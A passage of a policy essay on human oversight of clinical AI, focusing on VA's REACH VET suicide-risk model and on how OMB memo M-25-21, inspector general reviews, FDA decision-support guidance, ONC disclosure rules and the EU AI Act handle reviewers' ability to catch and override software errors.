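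The same could happen at VA. Managers choose the claims software and set the production targets, but the examiner makes the final decision and takes the blame if it is wrong. An insurer that has a doctor sign off on denials within seconds can likewise shift blame to the doctor. A court might divide the blame differently, but by then the employee may already have lost their job.

Green wants to keep people in these decisions. He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the justification. Where decisions need a lot of individual judgement, as they do in suicide prevention, he would allow a trustworthy algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

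His strongest claim is that even perfect oversight would lend legitimacy to a tool that should not exist. This is persuasive when the tool helps the state detain or watch people. It is less persuasive when a list prompts an offer of help, but it would be persuasive again if a hospital used the same list to refuse treatment or commit people to a ward.

### What improves review

Green's evidence shows how people perform under conditions set by researchers or employers, and some of those conditions can change. He also cites an exception in which staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that scores reports of neglect and abuse. One likely reason is that they had their own information about each family and did not depend on the score.

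Asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer can reduce their tendency to notice the evidence that fits it, and Green himself counts this among the promising methods. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a rating, their reasons were fairly evenly divided between having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they felt, trust in the AI was the main reason. Judging first therefore still allows reviewers to correct an oversight with the software's help, but it doesn't stop them from deferring to the software afterwards.

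VHA already asks clinicians to rate a patient's immediate risk after a positive screen without directly using the algorithm's score. This takes time, and Sterz and colleagues note that people like a system less when it makes them think first.

**Reviewers need enough time and fewer cases to check.** In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases and on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge.

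This suggests that a service with too few reviewers should choose which cases they examine. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* supports this idea. The AI was more accurate on easier chest X-rays and the doctors on difficult ones, so a strategy in which the AI went first and passed on the cases it was unsure about did better than either alone. But nobody then checks the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong, so reviewers should also receive a random sample of the cases it is confident about.

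These studies did not vary the time per case and count the resulting errors, so a hospital can't use them to determine how many minutes a chart needs. They do give reason to doubt that a 15-second review is effective.

Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors during training became better at detecting them later. The radiologists in Dratsch's study instead saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and most new users of reliable software will also see a run of correct outputs first. But Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

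**Feedback.** A reviewer can't correct her habits if she never learns how her decisions turned out. In suicide prevention, she can learn very little from outcomes alone. About one flagged veteran in 360 died by suicide within six months in the REACH VET evaluation, so a clinician who reviewed five newly flagged veterans a month would see one such death every six years on average. She would learn more from a colleague who re-read some of her charts and told her what she had missed.

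**Accountability.** In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggested that people who feel accountable for their decisions may resist automation bias, although his study did not test this. But if a hospital requires a written report for every override and nothing for agreement, it makes agreeing easier, as Sterz and colleagues warn. It could instead ask for a short reason either way, at least on a sample of cases.

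These findings don't refute Green. The gains are modest or untested in suicide care, and no study here shows a reviewer reaching the 80% in the worked example. But the studies do show that the quality of review depends heavily on the conditions an employer sets for it. It is therefore fair to ask an employer who promises oversight to provide good conditions and measure the result.

### Signs that review is working

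Override rates are the easiest thing to measure, and regulators already pay attention to them. Green cites European and British guidance that treats a decision as automated if the person agrees with the software too often. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a bad sign when the software is known to make mistakes, but other rates are hard to interpret.

The reviewer in the example who caught 30% of the errors made 34 overrides, 15 of them right and 19 wrong. Thirty-four overrides would have left 16 errors if all were right, 84 if all were wrong, and about 81 if the cases were picked at random. All these reviewers would have the same override rate, 3.4%, and an employer who set that rate as a target would reward them equally.

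A hospital can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting invented charts with known mistakes in her training queue, away from real patients' care, and counting how many mistakes she finds. The test needs a fairly large number of planted mistakes. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has a rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The queue should also include correct cases, or the test will favour someone who objects to everything.

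| Sign | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever disagree | Right and wrong overrides count the same |
| Planted errors caught | How often reviewers spot known mistakes | Staff may recognise the test, and real errors may be subtler |
| Time spent in the chart | Whether reading it was possible | An open chart may be unread, and an expert may be quick |
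| Written reasons | Whether the reviewer considered this patient | Staff can paste the same sentence every time |
| Changes in care after review | Whether review affects patients | Good care may need no change |
| Agreement with a second reviewer who has not seen the first decision | Whether the judgement is consistent | Both may share the same mistake |

VHA's records do not establish whether anyone reviewed a repeat flag from REACH VET. Recording the time spent in the patient's chart and a short written reason for the decision would help to show this.

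These signs concern cases that reach a reviewer. To find out what the software misses, someone also has to read a sample of charts from patients it did not flag. Counting deaths in that sample would be nearly useless, because at the rates in the earlier example, fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged patients would die by suicide in a year. That person would have to look for more common problems, such as a missed appointment that nobody followed up or a recent suicide attempt with no safety plan.

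## Government policy that binds agencies from within

When Evan Carey told Congress in September 2025 that he knew of no plans for AI to treat veterans in place of providers, VA already had to follow a written rule on human oversight that no VA official could change. The rule came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees how federal agencies are managed. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21, governs how agencies adopt AI and control its risks.

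M-25-21 is firmer than Carey's answer because VA did not write it and an outside office can find VA in breach. But most of the memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". The oversight duties apply only to high-impact AI, so their reach depends on which tools an agency puts in that category.

### How a tool becomes high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as people's rights, access to government services, or health and safety. A tool can meet this test with or without human oversight, so a clinician's signature doesn't exempt it.

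OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, which in health care include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An official who concludes that a tool used for a listed purpose does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

REACH VET assesses patients' risk, so its purpose is on that list. Its original model was a logistic regression, but OMB tells agencies not to treat any system as too simple to count as AI. Whether the score is a principal basis depends on the decision. When VHA flags a veteran for the first time, the score is the reason a clinician calls him that week, so it is clearly a principal basis for that call. When the clinician chooses his treatment, she relies on his chart and what he tells her, and the score only prompted her to review his case.

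An official who considered only treatment could therefore conclude in good faith that REACH VET is not high-impact. This reading is supported by a footnote in M-25-21, under which AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The more firmly VA insists that clinicians make their own decisions, the stronger its argument that the software is not a principal basis for them. If that argument succeeds, M-25-21 does not require VA to show that the clinicians' oversight works.

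### What agencies must do

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the tool before deploying it, in a way that reflects real-world outcomes
- write an impact assessment, which a reviewer who did not help develop the tool checks and an official signs to accept the risk
- monitor the tool for harmful effects and for changes in how it performs
- train and assess the staff who use it
- provide human oversight
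- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

OMB says agencies "must ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases." The AI should also have a fail-safe to minimise the risk of significant harm, when this is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. OMB accepts that some safety mechanisms have to act before a person could approve them.

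The clause leaves the agency to decide what is "suitable". It sets no minimum for a reviewer's time, information or authority to disagree. The training requirement covers part of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, but no agency has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. An auditor could easily establish a breach if VA had nobody reviewing flags, but if a clinician cleared each flag in 18 seconds, the auditor would have to argue over whether that oversight was "suitable".

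The right to appeal does little for a veteran whom REACH VET fails to flag, because he doesn't know there is anything to appeal. OMB recognises this kind of harm elsewhere in the memorandum, including software that "silently declines to take an action" in its account of AI risks. Monitoring is the practice most likely to help him, provided VA checks the charts of some unflagged patients as well as flagged ones.

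### The deadline and the ways around it

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses followed these practices. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue the AI.

That is a strong sanction for a tool that denies benefits or directs police. It would work badly for REACH VET, because switching off the model would also end the monthly list and the calls based on it. Officials who believe the calls help veterans have a good reason to avoid switching it off, and M-25-21 gives them several ways to keep a tool running without meeting every requirement.

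| Reason a tool escapes some or all of the practices | Who decides | What the agency must record |
|---|---|---|
| It only follows rules that people wrote, so it is not AI | The agency | Nothing under M-25-21 |
| Its output is not a principal basis for a decision | An agency official | Written notice and a public summary, if OMB presumes the purpose to be high-impact |
| It is a pilot of limited scale and duration | The chief AI officer | A certification that the agency tracks centrally |
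| The chief AI officer waives a requirement | The chief AI officer personally | A written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and a yearly certification |

A waiver requires a finding that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver could be sensible for REACH VET if, for example, an independent review were late. But an agency that acknowledges a tool is high-impact and requests a waiver takes on the most paperwork and publicity, while an agency that never classifies the tool may have nothing to publish. The chief AI officer, who enforces these rules, is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

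The pilot exemption matters for suicide prevention because a chatbot would probably first reach suicidal veterans through a pilot. People in a pilot should be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency should apply the minimum practices "where practicable". OMB does not define "limited scale and duration", so a pilot covering one hospital for a year might qualify.

A tool that does not meet OMB's definition of AI falls outside M-25-21, so an agency need not consider whether it is high-impact. VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Military Times that the department's disability claims software, Automated Decision Support, is not AI because automation does only what people program it to do. OMB's definition does exclude software that follows only human-defined rules. If Slaven is right, M-25-21 requires no oversight of the tool, however heavily a claims examiner relies on it.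 The boundary is not always clear, though. VA's AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), gives disability claims as an example of work that already uses AI techniques to extract information from documents.

### What VA has disclosed

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. VA's 2025 inventory has 367 entries, 215 of which VA designated as high-impact. MeriTalk reports that 138 of the 367 are deployed, 21 are in pilots, 136 are in development or acquisition, and 72 are retired. Some other press reports describe all 367 as operating.

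VA uses the high-impact label more than any other agency. Its 215 entries are nearly half of the government's 445, according to Government Executive. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 AI uses, more than VA, but designated only two as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register built from OMB's data. A large number of labels may therefore reflect an agency's candor rather than unusually dangerous tools.

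The 2024 inventory used two older labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", which also triggered minimum practices. Nextgov/FCW reported that VA applied them to 145 of its 227 uses, including all those related to suicide prevention. Government Executive (2025) counted four uses wholly or largely for finding veterans at high risk, including REACH VET. The labels did not carry over automatically because OMB changed the criteria in 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) lists REACH VET among VA's continuing uses without giving its new designation. Since OMB presumes patient risk assessment to be high-impact, VA should have either applied the high-impact label or published its reasons for not doing so.

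An inventory entry can describe the human role precisely. One tool that VA was developing in 2024 searches clinicians' notes for patients who have both an opioid use disorder and access to a gun. VA wrote that the software should notify a mental health clinician, who would then read the notes that led to the warning. This entry identifies who must respond, what they must do and which evidence they must review, which is more than Carey or M-25-21 specified. But it is a statement of intended use, and VA can revise it.

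The 2025 inventory also lists a new Veterans Crisis Line project, still in development, that would analyse call data to identify imminent suicide risk and evaluate how well interventions work. VA officials say AI for veterans in crisis is meant only to support clinicians' outreach and the training of crisis line staff. Military Times reports that VA also designated its website's chatbot as high-impact, which is relevant to Budzinski's worry about chatbots built for routine business.

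Worthington had promised that the inventory due in December 2025 would include the results of VA's reviews. VA published it at the end of January 2026, after a government shutdown had delayed most agencies. According to Military Times, the inventory tracks whether VA completed testing, impact assessments, independent review and other safeguards for deployed high-impact uses. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that VA's 2024 inventory had explained its risk management in more detail (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). She added that VA might be taking the same care without publishing the details.

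AI Analytics found no answer on pre-deployment testing for 318 of the government's 445 high-impact uses. VA has 215 of those uses, and at least 88 of them have no answer, even if all 127 answers the government gave came from VA. This doesn't show that VA broke the rule, since many of its tools are still in development or already retired. Agencies answered the question about a human fail-safe for 128 uses. They had one for 37, were working on one for 81, and said the requirement did not apply to the other ten.

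The inventory also doesn't show whether the duty to discontinue has ever forced VA to stop using a tool. Slaven told Military Times that VA discontinues any use it cannot bring into compliance. VA listed 72 uses as retired but gave no reasons, and it published the list two months before the deadline.

### The inspector general's findings

VA's independent Office of Inspector General (OIG) found a gap in these controls. VHA allows staff to use patients' health information in two general-purpose chat tools, the department's own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in a patient's records, ask for a summary or a draft note, and copy the result into the chart.

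In January 2026, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI tools. The acting director of the National AI Institute, which had three staff, and VA's chief AI officer led the work through an informal collaboration. They did not coordinate with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the tools. Pete Kasperowicz, VA's press secretary at the time, responded that clinicians use AI only for support and that VA staff always make the decisions about care.

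VA OIG's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. Inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues and judged 79 to be clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patient care. VA had not designated either tool as high-impact, so it had not applied the minimum practices.

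However, VA had designated Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact. It applied the safeguards even though the scribe was still in a pilot. A doctor who asked a chat tool to draft a note from a transcript was using AI for much the same purpose without those safeguards.

VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes something new. A better argument for VA's choice is that most people use a general chat tool for emails and meeting notes, and testing every such use as if it were medical would be wasteful. But M-25-21 applies to uses rather than products, so VA could have designated only the clinical uses.

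The inspectors cited a study in which AI wrote clinical notes and 1.5% of its sentences contained invented information. Of these inventions, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. A 50-sentence note would therefore have about a 28% chance of containing at least one serious invention, if errors are independent. The AI also omitted 3.5% of the clinically relevant sentences. These figures suggest how much a reviewing clinician may have to catch, although they don't measure VA's tools.

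VA had little way to tell whether clinicians were catching it. The inspectors searched its patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mentions of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify which notes AI had helped to write.

The reports do not describe anyone using these tools on REACH VET patients. But a clinician in the programme is meant to review a flagged veteran's whole record, and staff were sharing summary prompts for that kind of task. If the summary left out a missed appointment, the clinician could follow VHA's procedure and still not know about it.

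The inspector general made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs VHA. He answered in May 2026 and set April 2027 as the target date for all three.

| Recommendation | VA's response |
|---|---|
| Review how staff use the chat tools, and define permitted clinical uses, oversight responsibilities and ways to reduce risk | Agreed in principle. A working group will write guidance, including penalties for inappropriate use |
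| Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should apply to the chat tools | Agreed. Guidance will require testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training for clinical use |
| Add AI risks to existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed. The National Center for Patient Safety is updating the reporting systems and preparing educational material |

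VA agreed to much of what M-25-21 requires, but it did not commit to designating the tools as high-impact. The guidance could therefore improve practice without triggering OMB's requirement that agencies stop using noncompliant tools. The target date is a year after OMB's deadline, but that deadline did not apply to these tools because VA had never designated them as high-impact.

### How classification can disable the rule

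Other agencies have used the same discretion. FedScoop reports that several changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label from tools. Some of these tools may have been mislabeled to begin with, but removing the label also lets an agency get past the deadline with less work than meeting the requirements would take.

Agencies placed 110 uses in a separate category for tools that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has decided are not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the inventories, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer.

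Friedler's test would cover REACH VET and the clinical use of chat tools, since both give a person information for a decision about care. It would also cover many trivial tools, and agencies might respond with hurried paperwork for all of them. I still think the broader test is better for health care, because so much clinical software works by informing a person. A human oversight rule that exempts software whenever a human makes the decision leaves out the cases that most need it.

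The principal-basis test has legitimate uses. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents for the June report. They said this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions, and that they had checked the output against the original material. VA's clinicians could say the same about a draft note. However, the inspectors used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and tested, and VA had no such process for its clinicians.

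Classification also affects what the public can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products on a form instead of listing each one, but they must still report high-impact uses individually. An agency that decides a commercial chatbot is not high-impact may therefore avoid both the safeguards and the individual entry that would show outsiders they were missing.

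### Who can enforce the policy

OMB has the most direct power. It can demand an agency's documentation, hold periodic accountability reviews and take the results into account when it prepares the budget. But its director and the Secretary of Veterans Affairs serve the same president, and the administration wants agencies to use more AI. In April 2026 Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, welcomed the fact that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

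The inspector general can investigate and publish, but can't order VA to do anything. Still, its public warning in January prompted VA to give the National Center for Patient Safety a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre began working to add an AI category to the reporting system. The inspector general also notes that its findings don't establish legal liability, so a patient could not win a case just by citing them.

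GAO also relies on persuasion. In a review of how civilian agencies were following federal AI requirements, it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and advised 15 of them to correct their inventories. As of the September 2025 hearing, VA had still not updated its inventory as GAO had recommended, according to GAO (2025). GAO officials told Military Times that oversight needs a paper trail that an independent third party can follow. For REACH VET, that trail would have to include the missing records of what clinicians did about repeat flags.

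Congressional committees can use these findings when they question officials or decide on funding. The inspector general sent the January memorandum to the veterans' affairs committees and the relevant appropriations subcommittees in both chambers, and to GAO and OMB.

Courts will rarely enforce M-25-21 directly. OMB wrote it to control what agencies do with AI, and states in it that it gives the public no rights. A veteran who sued VA for ignoring the oversight clause would first have to overcome that statement. A court can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but the memorandum's call for "suitable" oversight is hard to turn into a specific step. A claim for damages after an injury does not depend on the memorandum.

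### Memorandum, regulation, spending condition or statute

VHA already requires a clinician to try to call every veteran whom REACH VET flags for the first time, but VHA can change its own procedure. The government could put this duty in four stronger forms, which differ in how hard they are to undo and in who can go to court over them.

| Form | How it can end | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
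| OMB memorandum | OMB replaces it | Practically nobody |
| VA regulation | VA repeals it after public notice, comments and a reasoned explanation | People harmed by the breach, in principle, because courts expect agencies to follow their own regulations |
| Condition on spending | Congress drops it, or it lapses with the funding, often after a year | Rarely a patient, though GAO can rule that VA misspent the money |
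| Statute | Congress passes another law | Anyone to whom Congress gives the right, and sometimes others harmed by the breach |

A new administration can quickly replace a memorandum. The Biden administration issued M-25-21's predecessor on 28 March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it a little over a year later. The inventory has lasted much longer. It began with an executive order from the first Trump administration, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes the Biden administration as building on that order. Congress also wrote the inventory into law, and it survived Trump's return to office. Congress has required OMB to issue guidance on AI as well, but the details of M-25-21, including its oversight clause, are largely up to OMB.

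A statute can still be weak if it is vague or has no remedy. A law requiring "appropriate human involvement" in suicide prevention would remain in force under several OMB directors but might achieve no more than the word "suitable" does now. A regulation requiring an attempted call within a week of a first flag would be easier to repeal but much easier to enforce, because a court or an auditor can establish that no call was made. A spending condition could be just as precise, but enforcing it by cutting off the programme's money would stop the calls it was meant to guarantee.

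### Bills in Congress

Congress has come closer to regulating the REACH VET model than to regulating how people use it. Senator Tester's 2024 bill addressed the model's variables. A law of that kind could improve the list of veterans the model identifies without requiring anyone to call them.

The current status of H.R. 8486 of 2026 is unconfirmed, as is whether it would require human involvement in VA suicide prevention. If both chambers do not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it. Takano, who expects to chair the House Veterans' Affairs Committee by then, could schedule a hearing on a new bill, but it would still need to pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

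## Product rules that require room for human override

OMB's memorandum binds federal agencies, but not private hospitals or the companies that sell them suicide-risk scores. Product law covers them too, because regulators can set conditions on the software itself, whoever buys it.

The United States and the European Union both use product law to protect a clinician's ability to disagree with software. American law exempts some software from regulation if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations, while European law will require makers of high-risk software to build in a way to override it and hospitals to appoint people able to do so. The European duties will start in December 2027 at the earliest.

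### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a category that can include software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, and software has to meet all of them to be exempt:

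1. **Inputs.** It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as a clinical guideline.
3. **Recommendations.** It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
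4. **Reviewability.** Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that nobody intends the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The reviewability condition is the closest this law comes to requiring room for human override, but companies have to meet it only to qualify for an exemption. A company whose software doesn't meet it can still sell the software by going through device regulation, and FDA can then authorise a product that needs no clinician's review. In 2018 it authorised one such product, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina.

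The test also depends on what the software is for rather than how clinicians use it, so exempt software does not become a device if a clinician never looks at the basis of a recommendation.

### Applying the criteria to a suicide-risk score

FDA's guidance has no example about suicide, so we can only infer how the agency would view a suicide risk score from a model like REACH VET if a company sold that model to hospitals.

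The model would meet the criterion on inputs, because diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits are neither images nor signals. A tool that analysed sounds from patients might not. FDA lists software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences as an example of a device it regulates. VA's planned crisis line project could fail for the same reason if the call data it analyses include the sound of callers' voices.

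Most of the model's contents are plainly medical information. Facts about the area where a patient lives, which VA's newer model uses, do not qualify as clearly. FDA accepts information that clinicians do not usually discuss if well-understood and accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed research, support its relevance to the patient's care.

The criterion on recommendations depends partly on who receives them. FDA treats anyone with a licence, registration or certification to provide health care as a health care professional, including nurses, psychologists and clinical social workers. Software that advises patients or caregivers is a device, so a chatbot that counsels suicidal users cannot use this exemption. Crisis line staff are an awkward case because VA officials do not consider them health care professionals. If a responder holds no licence, software that shows him a caller's risk score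 would fail the criterion, although it could meet the criterion if it showed the same score to a psychiatrist.

Reviewability is the hardest test for a model with hundreds of inputs. FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's purpose and inputs, how they developed and tested it, and how well it works for different groups. For each patient, the software should also show relevant facts and any missing data.

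In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the clinician has enough time and training to assess the evidence. But the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the data for the clinician to judge whether the results apply to her patients, and does not show which variables influenced the recommendation. FDA therefore treats the program as a device.

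A monthly list of names alone would fail for the same reasons. VA could have explained the scores from REACH VET's original model because it had a table of the model's weights. It could have shown the clinician, for example, that a recent psychiatric discharge raised a veteran's score. FDA does not require a model to be that simple, but the maker of a complex model has to find another way to explain each result.

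Passing this test would not make the clinician's review effective, because explanations do not reliably help people catch a model's errors. In its guidance, FDA recognises automation bias, including cases where people fail to act because software did not prompt them. But the software makes no recommendation for a patient below the threshold, so the clinician has nothing to review.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

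On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, and it issued a corrected version of the new guidance on 29 January. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026), said the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the statute. FDA did not ask for public comment before making the changes, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

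The most important change here is in how FDA treats risk scores. The 2022 guidance treated a score for a specific condition as a specific diagnostic output, which failed the criterion on recommendations. The maker of a suicide-risk score therefore faced device regulation no matter how well it explained the result. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its first example is a score that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

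FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the criterion on recommendations to the one on reviewability, reasoning that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The guidance gives examples of time-critical uses but does not define the term.

| What the software predicts | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, with no stated period | Does not intend to enforce device requirements |
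| Death or complications within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| A cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Death in hospital, using near real-time measurements to guide immediate action | Regulates it as a device |
| Suicide within 30 days or 12 months | No example |

A monthly suicide-risk score looks more like the top two rows than the next two. The difference probably depends on how soon the clinician has to act, and VHA gives the coordinator one week and the clinician another. An alarm that a patient on a ward may attempt suicide tonight would be different, because FDA regulates software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as a stroke or sepsis, and alerts staff.

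The cardiovascular example is an imperfect match because smoking and blood pressure are well-established causes of heart disease, while a suicide model may use hundreds of correlations that no guideline recommends. FDA says that adding genomic data without established relevance would bring the cardiovascular score back under regulation, and it might treat a suicide model's weaker inputs the same way.

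A decision not to enforce is also less secure than an exemption. The software is still legally a device, and FDA can change its position without a vote in Congress. The guidance does not bind FDA and gives patients no rights. A hospital that buys such a score can say that FDA does not currently regulate it, but not that FDA has found it safe.

### Transparency in health-record software

A separate federal rule covers what clinicians can learn about predictive tools inside their electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but the large vendors take part because Medicare penalises hospitals and many doctors who do not use certified products.

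In a 2024 rule known as HTI-1, ONC required certified software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool that the software's developer supplies. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2025. The list includes the tool's inputs, its intended patients, uses to avoid, measures of its accuracy and the steps taken to make it fair. It also includes the tool's intended role in decisions, for which ONC gives the examples "informs, augments, replaces clinical management".

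The rule requires a vendor to disclose whether it designed a tool to replace a clinician's decision, but it does not prohibit vendors from designing such tools or require clinicians to read the disclosure. For some items, including tests on outside data, the software can display a notice that no information is available.

The rule would probably have little effect on REACH VET, because VA built that model itself and the rule requires developers of certified software to supply the information for the tools they provide. Much the same is true for a hospital that adds its own model to a certified record system. The vendor must give the hospital a place to record the information but does not have to fill it in.

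In December 2025 ONC proposed removing these disclosure requirements, which it calls "model cards", as part of a wider deregulation of certified software. It is unconfirmed whether ONC has finalized the change. If it has, FDA's exemption is the main remaining federal reason for a private company to explain its suicide-risk score to clinicians. That reason has weakened, because a company that discloses too little now mainly risks scrutiny from FDA, which has announced that it wants to regulate less.

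### How a tool becomes high-risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI. A tool can qualify as high-risk through product safety law or because the Act lists its use as sensitive.

Most commercial suicide-risk scores would qualify as high-risk under the AI Act through product safety law. European device law covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes, including prediction. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, and an independent assessor called a notified body must examine it before sale. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a device that needs this assessment is high-risk if it is an AI system or has one as a safety component.

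A maker might try to avoid this by claiming that staff use its list only to decide whom to phone, not to guide treatment. As in the United States, much depends on how the maker describes the product. Hospitals that build their own tools may also fall outside the category, because device law does not require outside assessment of much of the equipment that health institutions make for their own use. That gap would matter for a European equivalent of REACH VET.

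Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes software that triages emergency patients, classifies emergency calls, or helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care. A public health service that used a suicide-risk score to ration therapy could therefore fall under the Act even if the score were not a medical device.

Some tools with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. This exemption is the European counterpart of the principal-basis test in M-25-21, but it is harder to use. It is not available to tools that profile individuals, which excludes a suicide-risk score because it uses personal data to evaluate someone's health. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), under the European Commission's draft guidelines, placing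 a person between the software and the decision does not remove a tool from the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

An American agency can argue that its software is not high-impact because a clinician makes the decision, but under the Commission's draft, a European agency would first have to show that the clinician can override the software.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

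Article 14 is about design, so it falls mainly on the provider, the company that makes the system. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider has to enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
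- decide not to use the output in a particular case, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

The first three abilities correspond roughly to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, which is why Baum and Laux describe the overseer's role as corrective. A monthly list of flagged patients could meet Article 14 if clinicians could see why the model flagged a patient, disagree, and have someone suspend the list when it went wrong.

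The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. The provider must describe these measures in the instructions for use, which have legal weight under Article 26.

Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

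Article 26 is more demanding than M-25-21's call for "suitable" oversight because it specifies what the reviewer needs. A hospital that appointed a junior clerk as the reviewer, with no power to contradict a consultant, would be in breach even if the clerk signed every case. But the article does not list time among the reviewer's needs. A regulator could treat time as part of "support", while a hospital could answer that the same article preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

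The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has already weakened a related duty, the general rule on staff training. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires trained overseers, a stricter rule, but only for high-risk systems.

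### The new dates and the route for medical devices

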